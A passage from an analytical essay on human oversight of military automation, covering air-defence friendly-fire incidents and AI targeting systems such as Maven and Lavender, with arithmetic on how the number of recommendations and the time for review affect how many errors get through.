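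A change of track number may have added to the confusion. The Vincennes first gave the airliner the number 4474, while the frigate USS Sides reported the same aircraft as 4131. The software correctly merged the two tracks and kept 4131. About three minutes later, the British destroyer HMS Manchester used 4474 for a friendly aircraft over the Gulf of Oman. A Vincennes operator called up 4474 for five seconds and got the data for that aircraft, which was about 200 kilometres away.

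The other aircraft was flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 and 450 knots that two crew members later remembered for the airliner. This suggests that someone may have read the wrong aircraft's data. However, the track number disappeared from the system about 40 seconds after the operator called it up, apparently before the reports of a descent reached Rogers, so it cannot easily explain why those reports continued to the end. The tapes do not record what Rogers or the officer beside him called up on their own consoles.

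General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, preferred a psychological explanation in his comments on the investigation. A medical team had suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure of a situation reject or misperceive data that do not fit it. Crist thought fatigue, stress and combat had contributed. The Predator crew at Uruzgan held on to their first interpretation in a similar way, but the Vincennes crew had far less time to correct theirs.

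The ship detected the aircraft seven minutes and five seconds before Rogers decided to fire. He knew of a possible threat for about four of those minutes and, according to Crist, actually had less than one minute to make the decision. Meanwhile, a gun jammed, and the ship turned so sharply at 30 knots to bring another gun to bear that books and loose equipment fell from the desks. An inexperienced officer at the air-warfare console kept pressing "engage" when the system required him to select a weapon. He found the correct button three seconds after Rogers had turned the firing key.

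#### Whether the errors decided the outcome

The senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about the false descent. Crist thought the last report of it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely that this one report had determined the decision to fire. He argued that the aircraft was low enough to attack the ship even at its true altitude. He also thought the F-14 label had made little difference, because the track would otherwise have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile" and the crew would have treated it the same way. He placed the main responsibility on Iran for letting an airliner fly into the area of a gunfight.

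Rogers's conduct gives some reason to doubt that the errors mattered so little. He had permission to fire at 37 kilometres but held off because the ship's receivers had not picked up the emissions of an attacking aircraft. Since he had already waited because one piece of evidence was missing, an accurate report that the aircraft was climbing might have made him wait again, although he had only seconds left.

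The crew of the Sides, about 33 kilometres away, judged the same aircraft differently. Two of them remembered identifying it as a commercial flight and telling an officer, who did not remember this. Their captain saw an altitude of 11,000 feet, considered the aircraft no threat and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane. But his decision was easier, because his ship was not fighting gunboats and the airliner was not flying towards it.

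The investigation does not support some later accounts that Aegis correctly identified the airliner. According to Crowe, nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. An operator labelled the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy" as soon as it crossed the coast, under a standing order for all tracks from Iran, and the computers displayed no indication that it was an airliner.

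The radar and IFF measurements were accurate, and together with the air corridor they fitted an airliner well. They did not prove that it was one, because Iranian military aircraft had also used Mode III and sometimes followed civil routes. One officer on the Vincennes saw the aircraft climbing and called out that it might be commercial, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge this. The crew's main failure was to overlook or misread correct data, and they trusted each other's reports more than the numbers on their consoles. This is close to algorithm aversion, except that Aegis had given them no recommendation to reject.

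### Patriot batteries, 2003

In Iraq, the Patriot batteries' own software misclassified two friendly jets, one as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the other as a ballistic missile, according to the public summary by the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. The jets were a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and the three people aboard them died. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* dates the incidents to March and April 2003.

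The summary leaves out which jet received which label, what the crews believed and how long they had, but either missile label would have made the decision seem much more urgent than an unidentified aircraft would.

The batteries had orders to defend against ballistic missiles and could also protect themselves against anti-radiation missiles, but they had no assigned role against aircraft. A jet was therefore in danger mainly when the software misclassified it as a missile.

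Two other sources could have revealed the mistake, but neither worked well enough. One was Mode IV, the encrypted IFF mode that allied forces used. It performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had secured the support for a proper fix.

The second was the picture held by other units. Airborne radar aircraft, Aegis ships and Patriot batteries all tracked aircraft, but they lacked adequate communication links and a reliable way to match tracks from different sensors, although planners tended to assume that they routinely shared and matched their tracks. A battery could be "very much alone", connected only to its own battalion headquarters, and sometimes weakly.

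#### Why trust was a poor policy

The batteries ran largely automatically, and the Army had trained their operators to trust the software. Both choices made sense against a heavy missile attack, in which people could not examine each target in time. But in 30 days of war, Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, more than 4,000 for each missile.

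With numbers like these, even very accurate software can produce many false alarms. Suppose it mistook one flight in 5,000 for a missile. It would handle 99.98% of flights correctly, but 41,000 flights would produce about eight false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so nearly half of all missile labels would be wrong. The prior matters here as it did in the IFF example. An operator who knew only that the software almost never misjudged an aircraft would trust a missile label far too much.

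The actual rate was probably lower, since only two jets were shot down. But several batteries could pick up the same flight on radar. The board estimated that Patriot units might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare fault could kill someone.

It is unclear from the board's summary whether the operators in either case approved the launches because they believed the label, which would be an error of commission, or failed to stop the software from firing by itself. They had learned to trust the software from their instructors, so this was not simply a personal weakness.

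Automation also helped Patriot crews engage all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight engagements succeeded, the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. If the system had required crews to approve every step slowly, they might have shot down fewer friendly aircraft but let a missile through.

The board nevertheless wanted operators to have more oversight and control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training. It also recommended fixing the IFF equipment and setting aside safe corridors for returning aircraft. An operator's approval would have been a weak safeguard by itself, because an operator who doubted the missile label would have had to check it with a poor IFF system and a weak link to headquarters.

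In another incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery that he took for an enemy missile site. Fox News reports that the battery had mistakenly tracked his jet and that he bombed a radar in response. Like the Patriot crews, he had to judge a threat from a signal and mistook an ally for an enemy.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

In December 2024, the Gettysburg was responsible for the air defence of the carrier USS Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea. On 21 December, the group launched its first attack on Houthi forces in Yemen. The Houthis answered with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles, sooner than the Gettysburg's crew had expected.

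Shortly before 2 a.m. on 22 December, an F/A-18F that had been refuelling other jets was approaching the carrier to land. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser's crew had misidentified the jet as a Houthi cruise missile. The pilot saw a missile rise from the Gettysburg and thought it was meant for a drone. When it turned towards their jet, he and his weapons officer ejected, and rescuers recovered both.

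About a minute later, a second F/A-18F was approaching. Its crew had just seen the explosion when the Gettysburg fired at them too. The pilot switched on the afterburners and kept a hand on the ejection handle. The missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet and fell into the sea.

#### Four weakened sources

The Gettysburg had several sensor streams that might have distinguished a returning jet from a missile, but there were problems with all of them that night. TWZ describes what Navy investigators found:

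| Source | Problem |
|---|---|
| IFF | Intermittent faults left old replies on the screen, hid some replies from the newer Mode 5 and failed to match others to shared radar tracks |
| Link 16 data link | The ship lost the connection repeatedly in the preceding days and hours |
| The ship's own radar | The crew had reduced its coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the firing |
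| E-2D, an airborne radar plane | Its radar was having problems |

The IFF faults were especially misleading. Several crew members said the ship often had IFF problems, but the people on watch did not know the system was failing at the time. A working IFF system would have identified the jets. An operator who sees no friendly reply has good reason to suspect an enemy if he thinks the equipment is working, but much less reason if he knows it is losing replies.

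Nobody had properly reported the faults up the chain of command. After the incident, the Navy found the same IFF software problem across its surface fleet. A senior officer said the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

The crew had also practised little with the rest of the group. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and had rejoined it three days before the incident. Its crew had not helped plan the attack on Yemen. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) likewise described a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment.

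#### Why investigators still called the decision wrong

Despite the many faults, the investigators judged the mistake avoidable. They called the decision to shoot wrong "when measured against the totality of information available" to the captain, meaning everything he could have used and not only the label on one track.

TWZ's account includes several facts that favoured waiting. The group had just sent out aircraft, so jets were likely to return to the carrier. The Gettysburg's crew disagreed about what they were shooting at, and some people called for a ceasefire, but others ignored or did not hear them. Several crew members knew that the IFF equipment was unreliable. Someone who put these facts together would have seen that the absence of a friendly reply was a weak reason to fire.

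The investigators also concluded that the captain could have found out about the equipment faults and the crew's lack of practice, and could have reduced the risk from both. They therefore called his decision "neither responsible nor prudent". In their view, he had low situation awareness and his team could not help him regain it. The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blames too little joint training, a lack of cohesion in the group and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that people on the cruiser did not challenge the mistake firmly enough.

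In the captain's defence, real missiles had been flying at the group, and hesitation could have killed many people on the carrier. The investigators accepted that earlier decisions, some of them beyond his control, had limited his options. They also had months to assemble facts that were scattered among people and consoles that night. But the second launch makes it harder to blame a single misleading reading. It came about a minute after the crew hit a friendly aircraft, so they had not recognised the first mistake or had not managed to pass the warning on.

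Crowe had judged Rogers by a more lenient standard, writing that, given what was in Rogers's mind, there was no other prudent or responsible course. The Gettysburg investigators asked what the captain could have known. By their standard, the correct altitude on the Vincennes's consoles would have counted against the decision to fire, even though nobody reported it to Rogers in the last seconds. The standard also affects what a navy learns, because investigators who ask only what the commander believed may excuse the poor reporting and unrepaired equipment that led to that belief.

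### Kuwait, March 2026

The United States lost three F-15E fighters over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, the third day of its war with Iran. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) says Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot them down during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected and survived.

CENTCOM, the US command for the region, said the cause was under investigation. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites unnamed people who suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter, but CENTCOM declined to comment. The Congressional Research Service's list *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October 2026, still gives no cause beyond friendly fire.

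It is too early to count the incident as an automation error, because the published facts do not show what the Kuwaiti forces saw or which system they used. If a fighter pilot fired, the mistake may have had little to do with a missile crew's display.

### Three errors that need different remedies

The other three cases all ended with missiles fired at friendly or civilian aircraft, but the people involved made different mistakes.

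| | USS Vincennes | Patriot batteries | USS Gettysburg |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system held | Correct altitude and IFF code, but no aircraft type | A wrong label: incoming missile | An incomplete picture with faulty IFF data |
| What the crew believed | An F-14 was descending to attack | Not published, but they had learned to trust the software | A Houthi cruise missile was approaching |
| Time | About 7 minutes from detection, under 1 for the final decision | Not published | About a minute between the two launches |
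| Main error | Disbelief or misreading of correct data | Trust in wrong automation | Ignorance that a sensor had failed |
| Remedy that fits | Show clearly whether an aircraft is climbing, and check spoken reports against the data | Correct the classification, and give operators control and a second source | Warn the watch when a sensor fails, and show which tracks it affects |

Telling the Vincennes crew to trust the system more might have saved the airliner, since the data on their consoles were right. The same advice would have made it even harder for a Patriot crew to question a false missile label. Telling operators to trust the system less could have helped the Patriot crews, but it would have given the Vincennes crew another reason to rely on each other's shouted reports.

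The Gettysburg's crew could not have learned from either instruction which part of the picture was wrong. They needed to know that the IFF equipment was losing replies. Being more suspicious in general could even have led them to ignore a correct missile warning.

The Vincennes investigation led to proposals of the first kind. Crowe recommended that designers consider showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens, and that they separate crucial information from the rest. He also wanted a senior air-warfare officer to confirm important reports, especially those that change the situation just as the captain is about to fire. Confirmation would have taken seconds, but the officer beside Rogers only needed to glance at his own console.

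A newer AI system could help with some of these problems but not necessarily others. A model that had learned to recognise a climbing airliner might have labelled the aircraft as one for the Vincennes crew, which Aegis could not do. On the Gettysburg, a model that received the same faulty IFF data could have made the same mistake as the crew, unless its designers had given it a way to detect missing replies.

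## How AI target recommendations change the work of review

The air-defence crews had only minutes to judge one or two tracks. Headquarters staff who plan strikes usually have longer, but software can now send them hundreds or thousands of possible targets a day, and someone has to accept or reject each one. How well people do this depends on how much time they have for each target and whether they can see evidence that would show when the software is wrong.

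The best-documented example is the American Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google helped at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, became the main industry partner. By May 2025 the system reportedly had more than 20,000 users.

### From data feed to yellow box

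*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the platform using public demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and a 2026 book by Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. Manson found that Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources say the number has since grown. The feeds include drone video, satellite radar images, ground radar, intercepted signals and written documents. Many came from equipment with its own data format, so analysts used to compare several disconnected systems and sometimes paper printouts from different terminals.

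Image-recognition models search the drone and satellite pictures for objects such as vehicles. When a model finds a possible target, the platform draws a yellow box around it on the user's screen. The box means that this part of the picture resembles the examples the model was trained on. It may correctly mark a truck without giving evidence of who is driving it or why.

Language models work on both text and detections. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, told Manson that they can take in thousands of detections and find patterns over time. They can also help analysts interpret an opponent's intent and develop courses of action. Palantir's tools let users ask the system questions in ordinary language and analyse documents they upload.

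Each extra layer can add errors. Suppose an image model is right 90% of the time when it labels a vehicle a rocket launcher. Given a series of correct labels, a language model is right 90% of the time when it infers that the launchers are preparing to fire. Both steps are right in only 81% of cases. A reader who gets the result as a fluent sentence can't tell which step is weak without opening the detections behind it.

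The language model can also change. Anthropic's Claude has done this work so far, but in 2026 the Pentagon ordered its suppliers to remove Claude after a dispute over contract limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Operators who have learned when one model tends to fail will have to learn this again for its replacement.

The user sees all this on a map. Besides the yellow boxes, the map shows friendly forces and no-strike sites such as schools and hospitals outlined in blue. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, a user selects a detected target and the software proposes aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The user compares their distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches the result, all in the same program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine systems.

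Before accepting a detection, the user can switch between sensors within the platform, for example to compare drone video with a radar image. But in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who had little idea why the machine had flagged the targets on his screen. He was sceptical at first, but changed his mind and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept".

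These accounts are compatible, because a user may be able to open the picture under a yellow box and still not know why the software chose that object or what it left out. The targeter's experience does not show how often others accept recommendations as readily as he did, or whether he was wrong to do so.

### What the speed figures measure

Manson says the platform could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 a day afterwards. Her book also quotes an unnamed official at the imagery agency who credited image recognition with a tenfold increase in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold increase. The two fivefold figures agree, but both come through the same reporter, so they support each other less than two separate measurements would. Neither figure shows what share of the targets were correct.

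Another common claim is that 20 people with Maven did work that once took 2,000. It comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a CSET study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the platform in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco's team interviewed participants between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one exercise. She reports that a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

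Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, repeat the comparison and add that Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory took part in the analysis. They use the comparison to argue that similar software could speed up ammunition supply and the planning of daily air missions.

However, the two cells worked under different conditions. The 2003 cell worked in a war, with civilians nearby and an enemy trying to hide. The Scarlet Dragon exercises began with simulations and built up to live fire at practice targets. General Michael Kurilla, who then commanded the corps, judged progress by how efficient targeting became. The exercises are good evidence that a small team can move targets through the process quickly, but they do not show how many civilian buildings the same team would recognise in a real city.

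Army leaders now hope to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting both the targets they choose and those they dismiss. If a cell of 20 people shared that work equally and each decision needed only one person, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

### Less time and more errors

All the inputs in this example are invented. Suppose 20 reviewers each spend an eight-hour shift only checking recommendations, for a total of 576,000 seconds. Suppose also that 10% of the recommendations are wrong and that reviewers catch fewer of the wrong ones when they have to hurry.

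| | 1,000 recommendations a day | 5,000 recommendations a day |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each | 576 seconds | 115 seconds |
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 500 |
| Share of these that reviewers catch | Half | A fifth |
| Wrong recommendations that pass | 50 | 400 |
| Share of accepted targets that are wrong | 5.3% | 8.2% |

The last row is calculated as if reviewers accept every correct recommendation. The number of recommendations rises fivefold, but the number of wrong ones that pass rises eightfold, from 50 to 400. If reviewers still caught half the errors at the higher speed, 250 would pass. The higher volume therefore accounts for 200 of the 350 extra errors, and hurried checking accounts for the other 150.

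More accurate software could make up for this. With 5,000 recommendations a day and reviewers who catch only a fifth of the errors, the software's error rate would have to be 1.25% to keep the number of missed errors at 50 a day. The headquarters could also employ 100 reviewers instead of 20 and give every target its original 576 seconds, but that would undo much of the staff reduction.

Reviewers can also divide their time unevenly. If 4,000 of the 5,000 targets are tanks in open country and take 30 seconds each, reviewers can spend 456 seconds on each of the other 1,000. This helps only if someone can tell in advance which cases are hard, and a house that the database wrongly lists as a command post may look easy.

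After the first reviewer approves a recommendation, lawyers, planners or the commander may still reject it before it leads to an attack. But they can catch an error only if they see something that the first reviewer did not.

### Why a second look may add little

Suppose 60 of the 100 wrong recommendations from the slower day contain a visible mistake, such as a bus labelled as a missile launcher, and the first reviewer catches 50 of those. The other 40 depend on a false or outdated record and look normal on the screen. The first reviewer therefore misses 50 errors, 10 visible and 40 hidden.

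If a second, equally good reviewer sees the same screen as the first, 40 of the remaining 50 errors are still invisible. The second reviewer would catch five sixths of the 10 visible ones, or about eight, leaving 42. A third and fourth reviewer would remove at most two more between them. By comparison, an equally good second reviewer whose mistakes were unrelated to the first reviewer's might be expected to catch half of the 50.

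The problem gets worse when software selects the evidence as well as the target. If a program flags a man because his phone was near a militant's phone on three days, it may display only those three days. The reviewer can confirm that the three records are accurate, but to judge what they mean, the reviewer would also need to know where the man was on other days and whether he lives next door to the militant.

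A useful second check therefore needs information from outside the recommendation. The reviewer could request a new image, search a separate list of civilian sites, or ask someone who knows the area. Each may take much longer than 115 seconds, so these checks are among the first things reviewers drop when the number of targets rises.

### Gospel, Lavender and Delta

Israel has used two AI systems in Gaza. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets, while Lavender reportedly scores people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, told the news site Ynet in 2023 that the military used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a new system produced 100 a day during the May 2021 war.

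In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an account of Lavender based on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers. According to them, the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and the army had relied on it heavily early in the war. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, mainly to check that the person was a man. At that speed, one reviewer could approve 1,440 names in an eight-hour shift.

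The officers also said that an internal check of a sample had found that about 10% of the names were wrong. Some belonged to police or rescue workers whose communications resembled those of militants. Others belonged to relatives of militants, or to people who shared a militant's name or had acquired a phone that a militant once owned. The 20-second check of whether the target was male would miss nearly all such mistakes and would mainly catch cases in which a woman was using the phone.

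The Israeli military rejected this account, saying it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources, and said analysts had to examine each target independently to confirm that it met the requirements of international law and military orders.

The Washington Post disputed parts of that denial in December 2024, again citing unnamed soldiers. It reported that Lavender did give a percentage score for how likely a person was to be a militant. It also reported that before the war the military had required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a prediction, but only one after the war began, and that some poorly trained soldiers had attacked people without any confirmation.

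Nobody outside the military can check these accounts against its records. The military's description of the rule and the officers' description of the practice could both be accurate, since a unit can require an independent examination and still leave no time for one. The 20-second figure comes from a single officer, so it is not an average, and that approval may have followed work by other analysts. But several sources in two investigations described weak checks, so the rule alone is poor evidence of what reviewers did.

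Ukraine's Delta is a shared digital map on which Ukrainian forces combine drone video, satellite images and soldiers' reports, mainly to show units where friendly and enemy forces are. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco group it with Gospel and Lavender because all three bring intelligence from many sources into military decisions, usually about targets, but they stress that the systems differ substantially. A wrong marker on a shared map can mislead many units at once, but a soldier near the object may be able to correct it.

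### The 2026 war in Iran

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, with help from Maven. CSIS says this was ten times what was possible before Maven existed. The Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory, summarising an April 2026 Euractiv report, says the US later struck hundreds of targets a day. It adds that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance, so Euractiv inferred much of Maven's role from the speed of the campaign.

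*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary, claims that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran. The claim needs better support, because the commentary was published in July but links the figure to a Reuters report of 20 March about the Pentagon's decision to fund Maven long term.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who led Central Command, said in March that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, but that AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. Even 1,000 strikes in a day would not show how long people spent on each decision, because staff can prepare and review targets months before a war. But old target files can be out of date, because a building's use can change after an analyst has approved it as a target.

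This seems to have happened at the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, where a US strike killed nearly 200 children and teachers, according to Hehir (2026) in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*. The site had once been part of a military base. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes a preliminary Central Command assessment, which found that American intelligence maps did not show that the building had long since become a school. By this account, the school was also on an AI-generated target list that people had not supervised adequately.

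Officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake and blamed human error. The two explanations agree that the maps were outdated and differ mainly on how much the software contributed. If people failed to update the record, the first error was human. Software that used the record could then have presented the school as a military site, and a reviewer checking the recommendation against the same map would have found a match. Maven's display outlines schools in blue, but this does not protect a school that the database lists as a barracks.

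A recent photograph or another source's list of schools might have revealed the mistake. These findings are preliminary, and a fuller inquiry could change the account of what the software did. But the case already shows that wrong data can lead a site to pass review, even if every later step follows the data correctly.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, tried to determine whether AI made mistaken strikes more common in Somalia, which a single strike cannot show. The Intercept and Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, published the investigation jointly on 18 November 2026. According to Manson's reporting, US forces introduced Maven's image recognition at a Somali airbase in December 2017. The investigation compared Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in the two years before that date with the two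 years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the counts.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Deaths per strike (arithmetic) | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so about 35 of the 54 additional deaths reflect more strikes and about 19 reflect more deaths per strike. The share of strikes that were harmful rose from 1 in 7 to just over 1 in 5, but with these numbers that rise could be due to chance.

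A larger problem with the comparison, which the investigation acknowledges, is that any of several other changes could have raised the number of strikes or civilian deaths without AI. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. His administration loosened those rules and let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. The military also began to use private contractors more.

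On 1 April 2018, a US drone strike in Somalia killed Luul Dahir Mohamed, aged 22, and her four-year-old daughter Mariam. The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023) published the military's inquiry. A task force had watched live video of people getting in and out of a pickup truck and recorded each adult male, but mistook the woman and child for one man. Some of the team were inexperienced. The strike took place under loosened rules, and the inquiry found that the team had followed standard procedures. The published account does not attribute the mistake to Maven.

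To separate the effect of AI from that of the rules, researchers would have to compare strikes with and without Maven in the same period and under the same rules. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, which makes it almost impossible to assemble enough cases, according to the investigation. The investigation found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, though the same data do not show that Maven increased harm.

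Palantir replied that its technology was critical to protecting civilians in war and had made the US military better prepared to fight responsibly and precisely. The statement quoted in Bot Mutiny contains no figures, and the article included no response from the Pentagon.

According to Manson's book, the first Maven models had a detection accuracy below 30%, and at times below 10%, in new terrain with uncertain conditions. These figures may not apply to Somalia, because engineers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone video from there. They are also several years old, and the image models have changed a great deal since.

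#### A correct detection in Syria

A model can also detect an object correctly and still contribute to a mistaken attack. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Shabibi, citing Manson's book, reports that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

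A man named Barakat later told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends and tore off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

If Barakat's account is accurate, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was deciding that its passengers were a threat, which the detection could not show. Without Maven, the vehicle might have passed unnoticed. During a raid, detecting an unseen vehicle could also save soldiers from an ambush, so better detection helps only if people can find out who is inside before they attack.

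#### Missing records in Iraq

In February 2024, a US strike on a parked car in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. Airwars identified him after the US military acknowledged a civilian death. Weeks after the strikes, a senior American official spoke publicly of using AI to help find the targets. But when Central Command was later asked whether AI had been involved, it said it "did not know", according to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026). Hehir reports that the department said it could not determine this.

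If the military does not record which target recommendations came from software, it cannot calculate how often the software's recommendations were wrong or tell whether reviewers rejected the bad ones. The acceptance rate alone is not enough to judge review, because a headquarters could accept 98% of recommendations either because the software is excellent or because nobody has time to check.

### The case that AI improves targeting

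Supporters of these systems point out that people already miss most of the data. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch, and some of it went unviewed. An executive at Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to examine a single day of the company's images. Without software to mark some of the important objects, analysts might never look at this material, and they cannot take into account a vehicle or a crowd they have not seen.

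Software can also free up analysts' time. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who led Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend about 97% of their time collecting data and 3%, or about 14 minutes of an eight-hour shift, analysing it. His estimate is informal, but it fits other descriptions of people moving information between systems by hand. If software halved the time spent on collection, an analyst with the same number of targets would gain nearly four hours per shift for judgement.

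Less copying should also mean fewer copying errors. Probasco describes the manual process as inefficient and prone to mistakes at several stages, from collecting data to matching weapons with targets. She also describes soldiers who checked a model well. They noticed that an algorithm performed worse when the weather changed, and they worked with its developers to improve it. They could do this because exercises let them see results quickly and talk directly to the engineers. In combat, it may take months to learn that a target was wrong, and sometimes nobody finds out.

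People also make serious targeting mistakes. NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and American forces attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite both as examples of mistakes that persist despite large staffs and rigorous procedures. A fair test would compare AI-assisted teams with teams using existing procedures rather than with a perfect analyst.

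The published evidence is much stronger on speed than on accuracy. CSIS says that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour or the quality of judgement, but its main measure is the Scarlet Dragon comparison, which covers staffing and performance in exercises. *Warification and the Illusion of Precision*, from the Lieber Institute at West Point, argues that AI tends to produce more targets, but not necessarily more accurate ones. To settle the matter, the military would have to publish how many recommendations were wrong, how many of those reviewers caught, and the same figures for the older process.

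How much the software helps judgement also depends on how commanders use the time it saves. If the 20 reviewers received only the 200 most important targets each day, they could spend 48 minutes on each, enough time to request a new image or consult someone who knows the area. Under the Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, the saved time would go to more targets instead.

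## Which measures help operators judge well

Even a reviewer with 48 minutes for each target can accept a wrong target if the screen doesn't show how weak the evidence is. Extra time prevents some errors, but preventing others requires a different display, a different division of work or better training. Much of the evidence on these remedies comes from studies of people outside the military. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of experiments on how far people rely on AI advice, found that 20 of 22 used lay people or online workers and about a third only simulated the AI.

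### Showing what lies behind a label

Operators can judge a "hostile" label better if they can see how old the data are, which sensors supplied them and whether any of those sensors disagree. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), which tested a language model's answers rather than a radar picture, people relied more on correct answers and less on wrong ones when they could open the sources. Sources can therefore reduce automation bias without causing algorithm aversion. People were also less likely to rely on wrong answers when the model's explanations contained inconsistencies.

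Opening sources takes time, though. In the earlier queue example, 30 alerts arrived each hour, each needed 90 seconds of work, and an alert took six minutes on average to clear. If the operator spends 20 more seconds on every alert looking at its sources, the average rises to 22 minutes. Doing this for only one alert in four raises it to less than eight. Designers could therefore show the age of the data and any contradiction on the symbol itself, so that operators know which alerts deserve a closer look.

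Software can also display its confidence in each case. This is more useful than telling an operator that the software is 90% accurate overall, which doesn't help them identify the wrong 10%. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, compared the two approaches with 30 instructor pilots in a moving flight simulator. Each flew 28 approaches with an aid that helped detect and handle ice. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw its current confidence. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work.

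A similar display helped soldiers less. In *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024) placed 36 active-duty soldiers in a virtual street and analysed the results of 29. A figure in uniform walked towards them, and they had to decide from its camouflage whether it was a friend or an enemy. In some rounds, a bar or a row of ten dots showed a simulated AI's estimate of how likely the figure was to be an enemy. The researchers found little evidence that the display changed the overall error rate.

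The estimate did seem to change which errors the soldiers made. Without it, they were cautious about calling anyone an enemy. When figures in clear camouflage started 75 metres away, about 18% of the soldiers' "enemy" answers were wrong without the estimate, compared with 33% when it was shown as dots and 39% when it was shown as a bar. These figures are imprecise, but soldiers who saw the estimate no longer showed their usual caution. The estimate was least accurate at long range, and soldiers answered after 3.3 seconds on average, so many may have trusted it too early. The pilots, by contrast, had time to notice that a response was failing and change it.

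The Gettysburg's crew instead needed a warning that their IFF equipment was losing replies. In the earlier IFF example, a silent aircraft had an 83% chance of being hostile if the equipment worked, but only a 33% chance if half the friendly aircraft could not answer. Suppose such a fault occurs on 2% of watches, and a monitoring program detects 95% of faults but gives a false warning on 5% of the other watches. Over 1,000 watches, it would give 19 correct warnings and 49 false ones.

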